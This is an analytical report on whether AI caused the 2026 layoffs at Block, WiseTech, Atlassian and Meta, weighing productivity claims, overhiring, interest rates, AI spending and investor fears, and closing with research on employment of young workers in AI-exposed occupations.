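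Without the layoffs, those other costs would probably have risen, so the layoffs saved more than $100 million a quarter. But product development cost $636 million in the third quarter, only 11% less than a year earlier, 商傳媒 reported, which suggests that Block spent part of the savings. In the spring, Block had already said that higher software and cloud bills were offsetting some of its savings on personnel.

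Block's results could also be strong this soon after the layoff if the departed employees had been working on products for 2027 or 2028, because a payments company can process transactions and collect interest for a long time with fewer developers. The 2027 results will be a better test of whether Block needed those employees. The company expects gross profit to grow by at least 15% that year.

The information on service quality comes mainly from Block. It reported that the rate of incidents per code change was over 40% lower in the first quarter than in the previous one, and that the rate kept improving after the layoffs. Customers would have noticed less of an improvement if the number of changes was rising quickly. If changes rose by half, a 40% lower rate would mean only 10% fewer incidents overall. Even so, the figures are not evidence that the cut quickly made Block's software less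 reliable.

Dorsey has since gained a commercial reason to say the experiment worked. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that in August he told investors Block was shipping products faster despite the layoffs and that other companies could copy its approach. By November Block was selling its internal tools to businesses as a platform called Builderlab, and it expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. This commercial interest casts less doubt on what he wrote in February, because goose was free for anyone to use.

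### Replacement or anticipation

To tell whether Block replaced staff with AI or cut them because it expected AI to do their work later, one needs to know what the tools could do on February 26 rather than by the autumn. Block has disclosed some of the relevant facts.

| Fact | If AI had already replaced the staff | If Block was anticipating | What Block has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person before the cut | Up enough to cover the whole cut | Up by less | Over 40% more code per engineer, enough for a 29% cut |
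| State of the automation | Finished | Unfinished | Some projects nearly complete, others not |
| Workload of those who stayed | No heavier | Heavier at first | Ahuja expected more work for them in the near term |
| Later hiring | Few of the old roles return | Many return if the forecast was wrong | A plan to hire in sales and AI engineering |

The workload is the most telling of these, because colleagues would not have had to take on any of the work if software had already been doing the jobs of all 4,000 people. Together with the unfinished automation and Dorsey's note to staff, Ahuja's remark suggests that Block made much of the cut in anticipation of future automation, although AI had probably already taken over a good deal of the engineering work.

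A list of the eliminated roles, with the tasks that goose handled in each before February, would be better evidence than any profit figure of whether AI made the staff unnecessary. New job advertisements would help only if they showed which of the old roles Block was refilling, because it had always planned to keep hiring in some areas.

Block would probably have cut some of the jobs without AI. It lost almost 1,200 employees in 2025, and the reviews in early February put up to 10% of the staff, or about 1,000 people, at risk. If those jobs are among the 4,000, ordinary downsizing could account for roughly a quarter of the cut, or less if goose was already a reason for the reviews. Nothing in Block's earlier reductions suggests it was about to dismiss the other 3,000 in a single day. Overhiring may explain why Block could spare so many of them, but AI, or Dorsey's confidence in it, better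 explains the timing.

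## Atlassian and WiseTech: cuts at software makers

WiseTech Global, an Australian maker of freight software, announced its layoffs a day before Block and made a similar claim about AI. Atlassian, the Australian maker of the project-tracking tool Jira, announced its layoffs two weeks later and was much more guarded about AI. RationalFX listed 2,000 cuts at WiseTech and 1,600 at Atlassian, which together make up 29% of the AI-attributed cuts outside Oracle.

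### WiseTech's plan to halve two departments

WiseTech planned to cut product development and customer service by up to 50%, and expected this to remove about 2,000 of its roughly 7,000 jobs. The cuts would start in the first half of 2026 and continue into the fiscal year ending in June 2027, when other departments could follow, according to WiseTech Global's *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026). In the same announcement, chief executive Zubin Appoo said that "the era of manually writing code as the core act of engineering" was over. He told analysts that the company would focus on roles "where we have seen AI dramatically improve throughput", Capital Brief reported. Manekar and Thomas of Reuters reported that he made an exception for people who sell or deal with customers directly, whose work he thought would still need plenty of personal contact.

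The headline of Michael West Media's *AI writing on the wall as WiseTech to cut 2000 coders* (2026) left out customer service and made the plan sound more settled than it was. By August WiseTech had cut about 1,200 jobs under the program, according to WiseTech Global's *WTC record revenue, up 79%, exceeds guidance EBITDA, up 54%* (2026). Michael West Media's *Local tech company defends AI job cuts as revenue soars* (2026) reported that WiseTech had cut another 500 jobs earlier in an efficiency drive. It also reported that Appoo received personal insults and a handwritten threat of violence in May.

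Most of the 1,200 probably left after the first quarter. In its results presentation, WiseTech Global (2026) put the program's savings at $3.5 million by the end of June, about a tenth of the $34 million it expected to save in a full year. That implies the jobs had been gone for about five weeks on average. RationalFX had already listed all 2,000 in March, so its entry for WiseTech counts planned cuts, as do its entries for ASML and ams OSRAM.

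### How much of the work AI had taken over

Appoo described gains that WiseTech had already seen, which implied that AI was already replacing workers. In August, the company reported that AI wrote or helped write more than 90% of its code, engineering productivity was up 45%, and support staff were completing tickets 22% faster.

By the same arithmetic as at Block, a 45% gain would justify 31% fewer engineers. WiseTech planned to cut 2,000 jobs, about half of two departments, which implies that the departments had around 4,000 people and that the 1,200 cuts removed 30% of them. The two percentages are close but only loosely comparable, because the gain in customer service was smaller and the productivity figure leaves out e2open, an American supply-chain software company that WiseTech bought in August 2025. WiseTech also did not explain how it measured productivity. As at Block, the dismissals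 themselves may have raised the average, and WiseTech had listed a "higher-performance culture" among the program's aims.

A 50% cut would require each remaining person to do twice as much, and WiseTech had not reached that level of productivity even by June. The last 800 or so planned cuts therefore seem to anticipate future productivity gains. WiseTech still expects further reductions, with another $40 million in annual savings by June 2027 from "high-performance teams" and AI.

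The company's output is harder to reconcile with a 45% gain. WiseTech delivered 1,827 improvements to CargoWise, its main product, in the year to June 2026, nearly 50% more than the year before. But 1,060 of them came in the first half, before it announced the layoffs, and only 767 in the second, when most of the staff were still there. The count is as crude as Block's count of code changes, and staff who had just heard that half their department might go were unlikely to do their best work. The second-half figure was still about a quarter above the previous year's half-year average. AI had probably taken over a real share of the work at WiseTech, perhaps as much as at Block, but the larger cut WiseTech announced in February fits Riemer's account of managers who cut first.

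### WiseTech's other reasons to save

WiseTech borrowed heavily to buy e2open. It still owed $2.2 billion at the end of June, and its net finance costs had risen from $3.5 million to $133.6 million in a year. The AI program's full-year savings would cover about a quarter of those costs. WiseTech told investors that its restructuring programs were helping it pay down debt sooner than planned, so the acquisition gave it a reason unrelated to AI to cut jobs.

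Mergers also create duplicate jobs. WiseTech reported $64 million of annual savings at e2open separately from the AI program, which suggests that it did not simply relabel merger cuts as AI cuts. The two may still overlap, because the February plan also covered e2open's developers and support staff. WiseTech could have classified a job cut there as either kind.

The $34 million saving works out to about $28,000 a year for each of the 1,200 jobs, far below the pay of a software engineer in Sydney. Part of the reason is that WiseTech records roughly half of its development spending as an asset, so cutting a developer's job improves this measure of profit by only about half of the developer's pay. Even doubled to allow for this, the figure suggests that many of the jobs were in support or in countries with lower wages.

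The need to pay for AI explains little of WiseTech's job cuts. The company spent only $10.8 million in the year on capital expenditure other than software development, licenses and patents, less than half the previous year's amount.

WiseTech also had governance problems. Australian authorities searched its Sydney office in October 2025 over alleged improper share trading by its co-founder, Richard White, and three employees. White denied wrongdoing, and the regulator later closed its investigation of him without action, as did the police in a separate case, according to The Queenslander's *Tech billionaire upbeat as firm moves past turbulence* (2026). The troubles hurt the share price and raised legal costs, which used up part of the savings from restructuring. That may have made managers more eager to show discipline, but the company's filings don't connect the scandal to the layoffs.

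### What Atlassian's chief executive wrote

Mike Cannon-Brookes, Atlassian's chief executive and co-founder, told staff on March 11 that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs, or 10% of its workforce. In the memo, which Atlassian (2026) published, he wrote that the company's approach was "not 'AI replaces people'", but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI had no effect on the skills or the number of roles it needed.

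The memo contains traces of all four ways in which AI can lead to a layoff.

| Point in the memo | Explanation it fits | Why it settles little |
|---|---|---|
| The cuts would "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" | Funding | Salespeople are not an AI investment, and he gave no split |
| AI changes the number of roles required "in certain areas" | Replacement | He named no areas and no numbers |
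| Atlassian tried to keep people with the skills for an "AI-first company" | Anticipation | It describes who stayed, and leaves open whether AI will do the work of those who left |
| The "bar" for software companies had gone up | Lost demand | He did not link the higher bar to AI |

Funding comes first in the memo and gets the most space, but Atlassian had no data center program comparable to Oracle's to pay for. If it cut a developer's job to hire a salesperson, AI was not the cause, because the company could have made the same swap in any year.

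The change in skills does not fully fit any of the four explanations. An employer that dismisses one engineer and hires another who is better with AI tools has cut a job because of AI, yet employs as many people as before. Atlassian also said it had tried to keep graduates. One would expect the opposite if AI was mainly taking over beginners' work, as Amodei and Farley had predicted.

More than 900 of the 1,600 jobs were in software research and development, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI*. This is only weak evidence that AI replaced these workers, for the same reason as at Amazon. When Atlassian (2023) announced an earlier round of layoffs, it listed recruitment, program management, and research and insights among the worst-hit teams. It described those cuts as "rebalancing" and denied that they were financially driven. In 2026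 it again described the cuts as rebalancing but acknowledged a financial motive.

The previous October, Cannon-Brookes had argued that creating technology is "not output-bound" and that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. He could still be right, since a company can shrink in 2026 and be larger in 2030. But engineering tools are unlikely to have improved enough in five months to explain such a change of direction on their own, and Atlassian's share price had changed much more in that time.

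### How fear of AI can cost jobs at a software company

Many software companies charge customers for each employee who uses the product, known as a seat. If a customer pays $10 a month for each of 1,000 employees and AI agents allow it to manage with 700, its annual bill falls from $120,000 to $84,000. The customer might also use AI to build its own version and cancel the subscription. Either way, the software company loses revenue and may have to lay people off, although AI has not taken over any of their work.

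WiseTech's products show why the fear is reasonable. The company is developing AI agents that it hopes will save logistics companies up to half of their labor costs. If those customers still paid by the seat, WiseTech would lose a fee for every clerk they no longer needed. In December 2025 it introduced a pricing model that moves away from seat fees and charges for transactions, and about 95% of CargoWise customers were on it by February.

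A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so worries about 2030 can halve it before any customer leaves and while sales are still growing. In early 2026 investors sold software shares heavily, fearing that AI agents would make conventional subscription software, known as "software as a service" or SaaS, obsolete. Traders called the slump the "SaaSpocalypse". By the week of the layoffs, Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January, The Next Web reported. WiseTech's had fallen by more than 60% since the previous July, according to Michael West Media, though its debt and governance troubles make that fall harder to attribute to AI.

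A lower share price can lead to layoffs even though it takes no cash out of the company. Technology companies pay their employees partly in shares. An employee promised $60,000 worth receives 600 shares at a price of $100 but 1,200 at $50, so after a fall the company must give employees a much larger stake for the same work or pay them more in cash. Investors who no longer expect growth in the distant future also want profits now, and cutting staff is one of the quickest ways to produce them.

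Atlassian was particularly exposed to both pressures. It had made a net loss in every fiscal year since 2017, according to Jones's *Atlassian Cuts 1,600 Jobs to Self-Fund AI and Enterprise Push*. In the quarter to June 2026, it reported an operating margin of 36% by its preferred measure and 12% under standard accounting rules. Companies usually exclude share-based pay from the first measure, which probably explains most of the gap. In the memo, Atlassian promised faster progress toward "sustained GAAP profitability", meaning profit under the standard rules. Those rules count share-based pay as a cost, so dismissing employees directly improves the result.

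This evidence is circumstantial, because Cannon-Brookes did not blame the share price, but the other explanations fit less well. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) mentioned a post-pandemic slowdown in the industry alongside AI, yet Atlassian's sales were accelerating. Its years of losses gave it a reason to cut jobs at any time, so they don't explain why it acted in March. By the counterfactual test, AI caused any cuts that Atlassian made to satisfy frightened investors, even if their fear was mistaken, because without AI they would have had much less to fear.

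### Results after the cuts

So far Atlassian's customers are spending more, despite investors' fears. Its revenue grew 28% in the quarter to June, and existing customers were spending over 20% more than a year earlier. Cannon-Brookes told analysts on the August earnings call that the company was seeing "stronger seat expansion", meaning that customers were paying for more users. If the sell-off was behind the layoffs, people lost their jobs because investors expected a fall in demand that had not begun.

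The accounts also suggest that the layoffs made Atlassian more profitable, but that it could have become profitable without them. In the quarter to March, it made an operating loss of $56.3 million after $223.8 million in restructuring charges. Without those charges it would have made about $168 million, and the cuts had little time to save money by then. In the following quarter it made roughly $212 million on slightly lower revenue. If the whole improvement of about $45 million came from the layoffs, they were saving around $110,000 a year per job, which is plausible.

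On November 5 Atlassian reported that quarterly revenue had grown by about 24%, but its shares fell by roughly $30 within minutes because it forecast growth of only about 13.75% for the full year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026). Part of the expected slowdown has little to do with AI and comes from customers moving from software on their own servers to Atlassian's cloud service. Cloud revenue was still growing by 31%.

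WiseTech's results were more mixed. CargoWise revenue rose 11% in the year to June, short of the company's forecast of 14% to 21%, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets told Michael West Media. Growth was still 11% through October, though managers thought total earnings might beat their forecast. The sales shortfall weakens the idea that faster coding was speeding up WiseTech's growth, but it isn't evidence that the AI tools failed, because most of the dismissed staff had left only shortly before the year ended.

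Neither company's profits can show who is doing the work now. Atlassian's finance chief said in August that it would keep expanding its enterprise sales operation, as promised in the March memo. The number of engineers it employs will be more revealing, since Cannon-Brookes has publicly predicted that it will have more of them by 2030.

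## Meta: testing the overhiring and interest-rate explanation

Overhiring explained why Amazon and Block had jobs to spare better than it explained when they made the cuts. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the explanation to nearly every large company and thought it ruled out AI as a cause. Meta is a good test of his argument because he sits on its board, it nearly doubled its staff between 2019 and 2022, and it reports its headcount every quarter. RationalFX listed only 2,200 cuts at Meta in the first quarter of 2026, but on April 23 the company announced that it would lay off a tenth of its staff.

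### Andreessen's argument

In March 2026 the podcast host Harry Stebbings asked Andreessen why every chief executive he met was freezing or reducing headcount. Andreessen blamed interest rates and overhiring, according to a transcript on Versolexis.

During the pandemic, the US Federal Reserve cut the federal funds rate to almost zero, which made borrowing cheap. Companies also sent their office workers home, and Andreessen thought this led to a "complete loss of discipline" in hiring, according to Moneywise's *Big Tech cut 80,000 jobs and blamed AI* (2026). The Fed then raised the rate above 5% by 2023, and companies had to redo their financial plans because their "cost of capital went up five points". But in his view they never let go of all the extra people they had hired. He thought essentially every large company was overstaffed by at least 25%, most by 50% and many by 75%, and that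 AI had finally given them the "silver bullet excuse" to cut staff.

Andreessen added that until December 2025 AI had not been good enough to do any of the jobs companies were cutting, so "It just can't have been AI" (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). This is the weakest step in his argument, because the disputed layoffs came between January and March 2026, after the date when he thought the tools became good enough. A later date would still have ruled out only that AI had replaced workers, not that companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI or to fund it.

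Andreessen has interests on both sides. His firm invests in AI companies, such as the voice-software maker ElevenLabs, that would suffer if the public blamed AI for unemployment. But he was a Meta director while it was hiring freely, so overhiring is an awkward explanation for him to offer, and he is in a good position to know about it. In May, shortly after Meta's big layoff, he argued on another podcast that AI was superior to human workers, Common Dreams reported. That is hard to reconcile with his March claim that the idea of AI displacing labor was "100% incorrect", though he could reply that better tools will create more jobs than they remove.

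### How overstaffed was Meta?

Andreessen offered no evidence for his percentages, and it isn't clear what they are percentages of. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 (Meta, 2026). If he meant that between a quarter and three-quarters of employees were surplus, Meta could have dismissed between 20,000 and 59,000 people. If he meant that companies have 25% to 75% more people than they need, Meta's surplus was between 16,000 and 34,000. Cutting 34,000 jobs would return Meta to about 45,000 employees, its size before the pandemic, while cutting 59,000 would leave it with about 20,000.

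The table shows Meta's headcount, from its published results, alongside its revenue, its investment and the federal funds rate. Headcount and rates are year-end figures unless stated otherwise.

| Year | Employees | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Federal funds rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45,000 | $71 billion | $16 billion | 1.5% to 1.75% |
| 2020 | 59,000 | $86 billion | $16 billion | 0% to 0.25% |
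| 2021 | 72,000 | $118 billion | $19 billion | 0% to 0.25% |
| 2022 | 86,000 | $117 billion | $32 billion | 4.25% to 4.5% |
| 2023 | 67,000 | $135 billion | $28 billion | 5.25% to 5.5% |
| 2024 | 74,000 | $165 billion | $39 billion | 4.25% to 4.5% |
| 2025 | 79,000 | $201 billion | $72 billion | 3.5% to 3.75% |
| 2026 | 75,000 in June, or 67,000 without those laid off in May | $182 billion in nine months | $130 billion to $145 billion, as planned in July | 3.75% to 4% in October |

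Andreessen's account fits the years to 2023 well. Meta added about 41,000 people in three years, which The Stanford Review also pointed to. In 2022 its revenue slipped, interest rates jumped, and it began the first of two rounds of layoffs that cut more than 21,000 jobs by the end of 2023. The 2022 headcount still includes most of the 11,000 people it laid off that November. In 2023 Meta's revenue grew by more than 15% even though it had cut over a fifth of its staff. That is the best evidence for the lower end of his range, because Meta would probably have struggled if it had needed all those people.

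The surplus is much harder to find by the end of 2025. Meta's revenue per employee was about $1.6 million in 2019, $1.4 million in 2022 and $2.5 million in 2025. At the 2019 ratio, its 2022 revenue would have supported about 74,000 people. Meta's peak workforce was roughly a sixth more than that, a smaller excess than even Andreessen's minimum. Its 2025 revenue would have supported more than 125,000. The ratio is a lenient test for an advertising company, since software can sell more ads at higher prices without more staff, and Andreessen might well reply that Meta was already overstaffed in 2019. But anyone who thinks a company has tens of thousands of unneeded employees should be able to name a measure that shows it, and Andreessen didn't name one.

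Meta's managers do not seem to have believed they had too many employees either. In 2024 and 2025 they hired about 11,500 more people than left, which reversed 60% of the previous fall in headcount. In April 2026 they still had 6,000 open roles that they had intended to fill. Meta may have had too many employees of one kind and too few of another. Meta (2025) warned investors that its pay bill would keep rising in 2026 because of people it had hired during 2025, many of them for AI. But a company can replace one kind of employee with another in any year, and needing to do so is different from having too many employees overall.

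The first-quarter cuts barely changed Meta's headcount. Meta laid off more than 1,000 people early in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and made further cuts in March that affected staff in the Seattle area, according to The Spokesman-Review. Meta (2026) reported 77,986 employees at the end of March, about 900 fewer than in December. If the tally's figure of 2,200 job cuts is right, Meta was hiring faster than people were resigning, unless the headcount still included some of the dismissed employees.

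### How interest rates reach a company with cash

Higher interest rates hurt companies that have to borrow. Meta had $81.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, more than its $58.7 billion of long-term debt, so if Andreessen is right, rates must have affected it some other way.

Interest rates affect a company's hiring partly by changing the return it demands from a project. Suppose a team costs $100 million and its product will bring in $115 million four years later. If safe investments pay nothing, the company gains $15 million. If they pay 5% a year, it could have turned the same $100 million into about $122 million without hiring anybody. Projects that take years to bring in money look worse as rates rise, and technology companies have many such projects.

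The same arithmetic applies to share prices. Ignoring risk, a profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth $100 today if interest rates are zero, but $61 if they are 5%. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) attributed a new round of technology layoffs partly to higher rates, which had led many companies to aim for profit instead of revenue growth.

Rates also affect the companies around a large employer. Venture investors invest less in start-ups when safer investments pay well, and the start-ups then hire fewer people and spend less on advertising and cloud services. Ordinary businesses that borrow to buy software may postpone buying it. The venture investor Tunguz noted that the number of software developers in the US grew from 3.2 million in 2010 to 4.7 million in 2022, mostly while rates were near zero, and fell by 4.3% after the Fed raised them. The correlation is imperfect, since the Fed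 also raised rates from 2016 to 2018 and developer employment kept growing.

None of this explains much about Meta in 2026. Its revenue in the first quarter was 33% higher than a year earlier, so its customers were not holding back on spending. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates would have earned Meta about $800 million more a year on its cash and cost it less than $600 million more on its debt, even if all its debt had carried variable rates. The demand for higher returns does apply to Meta, but Andreessen's figure of five percentage points overstates it. The federal funds rate is an overnight rate, while investors judge a ten-year project by long-term rates, which rose less. Meta was also almost doubling its investment in data centers, which makes it odd to say that costly capital made it careful about salaries.

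The explanation fits companies that lose money or have large debts better than it fits Meta, which earned about $60 billion in 2025. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, lost $460 million that year and was laying off 16% of its workforce, according to the Miami Herald. Snap depends more on investors' willingness to wait for profits, and investors can now earn a decent return from government bonds. WiseTech, which had a large acquisition loan, and Oracle also had reason to care about interest rates, but Oracle had borrowed for data centers.

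### Why cut in 2026?

Meta added about 7,000 people in 2024, although the federal funds rate stayed at its peak until September. By the end of 2025 the Fed had lowered the rate by 1.75 percentage points, and four months later Meta announced its largest layoff since the 21,000 cuts of 2022 and 2023, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta cuts 10% of staff, cancels 6,000 open roles* (2026) noted. If interest rates drove the layoffs, one would expect the opposite, with Meta continuing to shrink while rates were high and cutting less as they fell.

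Defenders of the explanation can answer that interest rates are still well above zero. The Fed kept its rate at 3.75% to 4% on October 28, 2026 (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026), and *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026) reported that traders were betting on an increase in December. A start-up that had put off layoffs in the hope that low rates would return might by then have given up. Meta was not in that position, since it raised $24.9 billion by issuing debt in the second quarter of 2026, which it would hardly have done if borrowing costs were forcing it to cut back.

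They can also answer that companies correct their mistakes slowly. Managers do not know exactly which jobs are surplus, severance is expensive, and large layoffs frighten the people who stay, so a company may prefer several rounds to one big one. This explanation is reasonable for Amazon, which has cut office jobs in several rounds since 2023. It fits Meta less well. Fortune (2026) described four years of layoffs there that might look similar, but Meta grew between layoffs, when a company still correcting its overhiring should have shrunk.

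A better reply is that Meta overhired a second time. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 who were leaving because of the May layoff. Without them it had about 67,500, almost exactly as many as at the end of 2023. The cut and the hiring slowdown reversed two years of growth, as one would expect if managers had decided that the hiring in those years was a mistake. But this does little to support Andreessen's explanation, because near-zero rates and the switch to remote work cannot have caused hiring in 2024 and 2025. Meta did that hiring after interest rates had risen and during a race to build AI.

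Companies also copy one another. Amazon, Block, Atlassian and Oracle had all made large cuts by the end of March, and Microsoft announced its voluntary departures on the same day Meta announced its layoffs. A board that sees rivals manage with fewer people will ask why its own company cannot. Layoffs are also safer when rivals are not hiring, since the best employees have fewer places to go. This probably helps explain why so many companies cut in the same few months, but it favors neither explanation, because a company can just as easily copy a rival's bet on AI as its cost-cutting.

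### What Meta gave as its reason

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told staff in a memo that the company was making the April cuts to "run the company more efficiently" and to "offset the other investments we're making". She called this a difficult tradeoff. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the memo was genuine, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Gale did not mention the pandemic, and the passages quoted in the press do not name AI. Fortune (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, and Washington Examiner's *Meta to cut roughly 8,000 employees as it plans massive AI budget* (2026) both took the "other investments" to mean AI spending.

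They were almost certainly right, since Meta had no other investment of comparable size. When Gale wrote the memo, the company planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital projects in 2026. Its business had brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025, so even the low end of the plan would have used up nearly all of that. Six days later Meta raised the range to between $125 billion and $145 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive. Experts had already told Fortune (2025) in July 2025 that large technology companies were cutting staff to free money for AI.

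As at Oracle, the savings were small compared with the planned increase in capital expenditure. If each job cost Meta $500,000 a year, the 8,000 cuts would save $4 billion a year, or 6% to 9% of that increase. Dropping the 6,000 open roles as well would bring the saving to $7 billion, or 11% to 16%. Severance for the May layoff cost $1.18 billion, about $150,000 a person, so Meta would recover it within about four months.

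Meta was also paying some of its employees much more. Its stock compensation expense was $7.7 billion in the second quarter, 58% more than a year earlier, while its headcount was 1% lower. Over a full year, that increase would come to about $11 billion, nearly three times what the layoffs would save. Part of those savings was therefore in effect going to other people, probably largely to the AI specialists Meta had hired in 2025. In May, Meta also moved thousands of existing employees into AI roles, according to Common Dreams.

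By the summer, Meta's cash was clearly under pressure. Free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter, from $8.5 billion a year earlier. The company bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. In the third quarter, Meta (2026) reported an operating margin of 20%, half the level of a year earlier, because costs had risen by 68% and revenue by only 26%. Legal settlements contributed to this (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), but capital expenditure had nearly doubled.

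Some evidence from Meta also supports the displacement side. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors early in the year that AI would "dramatically change the way that we work" in 2026 and spoke of a need to flatten teams. This was a forecast, so it fits anticipation better than replacement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the company had attributed the layoffs partly to the effects of AI. Finance chief Susan Li gave firmer evidence on Meta's January earnings call, saying that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents. With that gain, Meta could have produced the same amount with 23% fewer engineers, or kept them all and built more, so the figure does not show how many of the 8,000 jobs AI had taken over.

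Meta's earlier failure in virtual reality may explain some of the cuts better than interest rates do. Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, had 15,000 employees in January 2026, and in March the company said it would close Horizon Worlds, the division's virtual world. Riemer raised the possibility that Meta was presenting this failure as an AI success. Reality Labs lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, twice what the May layoff would save in a year, so Meta would have had good reason to shrink the division even without AI. But Meta had tolerated similar losses for years, and its operating margin was 41% in the quarter before the announcement. By the counterfactual test, the AI budget probably caused most of the April cut, and failures like Reality Labs influenced which jobs Meta eliminated.

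### Earlier slumps

The Washington Post found that Amazon, Google and Meta together employ roughly as many people as they did during the hiring boom in 2022, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *What if Tech Company Layoffs Aren't All About AI?*. The Post inferred that big technology companies may be changing whom they employ and what they work on, at the same or higher cost, rather than shrinking their workforces. Meta's share-based pay costs fit that description well.

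The combined headcount is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses. If the Post added up the companies' total headcounts, a modest rise in warehouse staff could offset a large fall in office staff at all three. Taken at face value, the finding counts against both sides, because we would expect the companies to be smaller if AI had already displaced many workers or if they had corrected their overhiring. Meta, however, was 9% smaller at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022, and will be more than 20% smaller once the people laid off in May have left.

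The Economist made a broader case against blaming AI in *The tech jobs bust is real. Don’t blame AI (yet)*, published on April 16, 2026. It compared the present slump with the 2000s, when technology's share of employment hardly grew in the US, Australia, Britain and Canada. That slump began with the dotcom crash of 2000. Companies later saved money by sending work to Indian IT firms, and from 2004 rising US interest rates discouraged businesses from buying software and computers. The magazine saw the same sequence after 2022, with a hiring binge, a jump in interest rates, weaker IT investment in 2023 and more outsourcing. US imports of services related to cloud computing and data storage more than doubled between 2021 and 2024.

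The aftermath of the dot-com crash is the best historical support for a slow correction. Technology hiring was still soft in 2006 and 2007, six or seven years after the crash, so a layoff in 2026 could stem from decisions made in 2021. It is also easy to blame AI for an older problem because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just as the pandemic hiring boom was ending. Fortune (2025) noted that this coincidence makes the effects hard to separate.

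But the comparison explains a long period of weak hiring better than it explains sudden large layoffs at companies whose sales are booming. Many of the companies that cut jobs after 2000 were running out of money and had to close, whereas Meta was growing faster than at any time since 2021. The Economist also argued that AI could not have done much to slow recruitment until "the past few months", when coding assistants had become good enough and had spread through technology companies. Those months include the first quarter of 2026.

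### The tax on research salaries

A change in US tax law is a less familiar explanation. Until 2022, companies could deduct the full cost of research, including software developers' salaries, from their taxable profit in the year they spent the money. Starting that year, they had to spread the deduction for work done in the US over five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first.

The effect on a small company could be severe. Suppose a start-up takes in $10 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule it would owe no tax, because it made no profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it would have a taxable profit of $9 million and owe about $1.9 million at the 21% corporate rate. It might have to lay off some developers to pay the tax. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, included this rule among the temporary forces that it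 thought explained weak hiring better than AI did.

For a large, profitable company, the rule mostly delayed deductions. It may have made Meta's 2022 and 2023 layoffs slightly more attractive, but it cannot explain those of 2026, because a July 2025 law let companies deduct US research costs immediately again. Meta paid $2.0 billion in income taxes in the first half of 2026, compared with $5.5 billion a year earlier. Not all of that drop came from the change in the research rule, but it was almost as large as the amount the May layoff would save in a year. In the first quarter, Meta also booked an $8.0 billion tax benefit because of new Treasury guidance on research costs from the years of the stricter rule. If taxes on research had been holding back its hiring, Meta should have been hiring engineers by then.

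The objection is weaker for small companies. A start-up that closed in 2023 did not reopen when Congress changed the law, and its customers and employees had gone elsewhere. The tax rule may therefore help explain why there are fewer technology jobs than there might have been, even though it no longer gives companies a reason to cut them.

### Are spare employees a mistake?

The technology writer Anil Dash, in *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (2026), agreed with Andreessen that AI was an excuse for layoffs but called the story about overhiring and low interest rates "bullshit". He argued that idle employees are a waste in a small team but that a large organization needs some in reserve, because it loses more by having nobody free to start a new project than it saves on salaries. Both Andreessen and his critics usually assume instead that a company with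 more people than it needs has made an error. Dash thought executives were using AI as cover to cut people they had long wanted to be rid of, push down pay and make the remaining employees too afraid to object.

Meta's record gives the first part of this some support. It cut more than 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023 and then spent two years hiring, which suggests that it had cut too deeply, although it may also have dismissed people with the wrong skills. In May 2026 it staffed its AI projects partly by moving thousands of people from other work, which it could not have done without spare staff. This is the kind of flexibility Dash had in mind.

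Dash did not estimate how large the reserve should be, so his argument cannot rule out that Meta's 86,000 employees in 2022 were too many. His claim about motives is harder to test. Meta's share-based pay rose steeply, so it was not trying to hold down the pay of everyone it employed. But very large packages for a few hundred AI researchers can raise the average even while ordinary engineers lose bargaining power, and Meta's accounts do not separate the two groups.

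## What employment data show about AI and tech jobs

When Meta laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026, it also dropped plans to fill 6,000 open roles, which layoff counts don't include. If AI mainly leads employers to hire fewer people, layoff announcements won't show most of its effect on jobs.

Layoff announcements can also overstate job losses. A programmer who leaves Block and starts at a bank days later still counts as a lost job, because no tracker subtracts the new one. Such moves are common in the industry. In the first half of 2026, Israeli tech companies laid off an average of 2.8% of their employees and lost another 4.3% to resignations, but their new hires equaled 8% of their workforce, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026). Most of the companies had laid people off, but as a group they were probably growing slightly.

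Announcements also don't show what would have happened without AI. To estimate that, economists need a comparison group. Most compare occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or assist, which is high for programmers and low for construction workers. If employment in more exposed occupations falls behind after AI tools spread, the cause may be AI or anything else that hit office work harder than manual work in the same years. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to separate AI's effect from those other causes.

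### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence for an AI effect concerns workers aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and measures how employment has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

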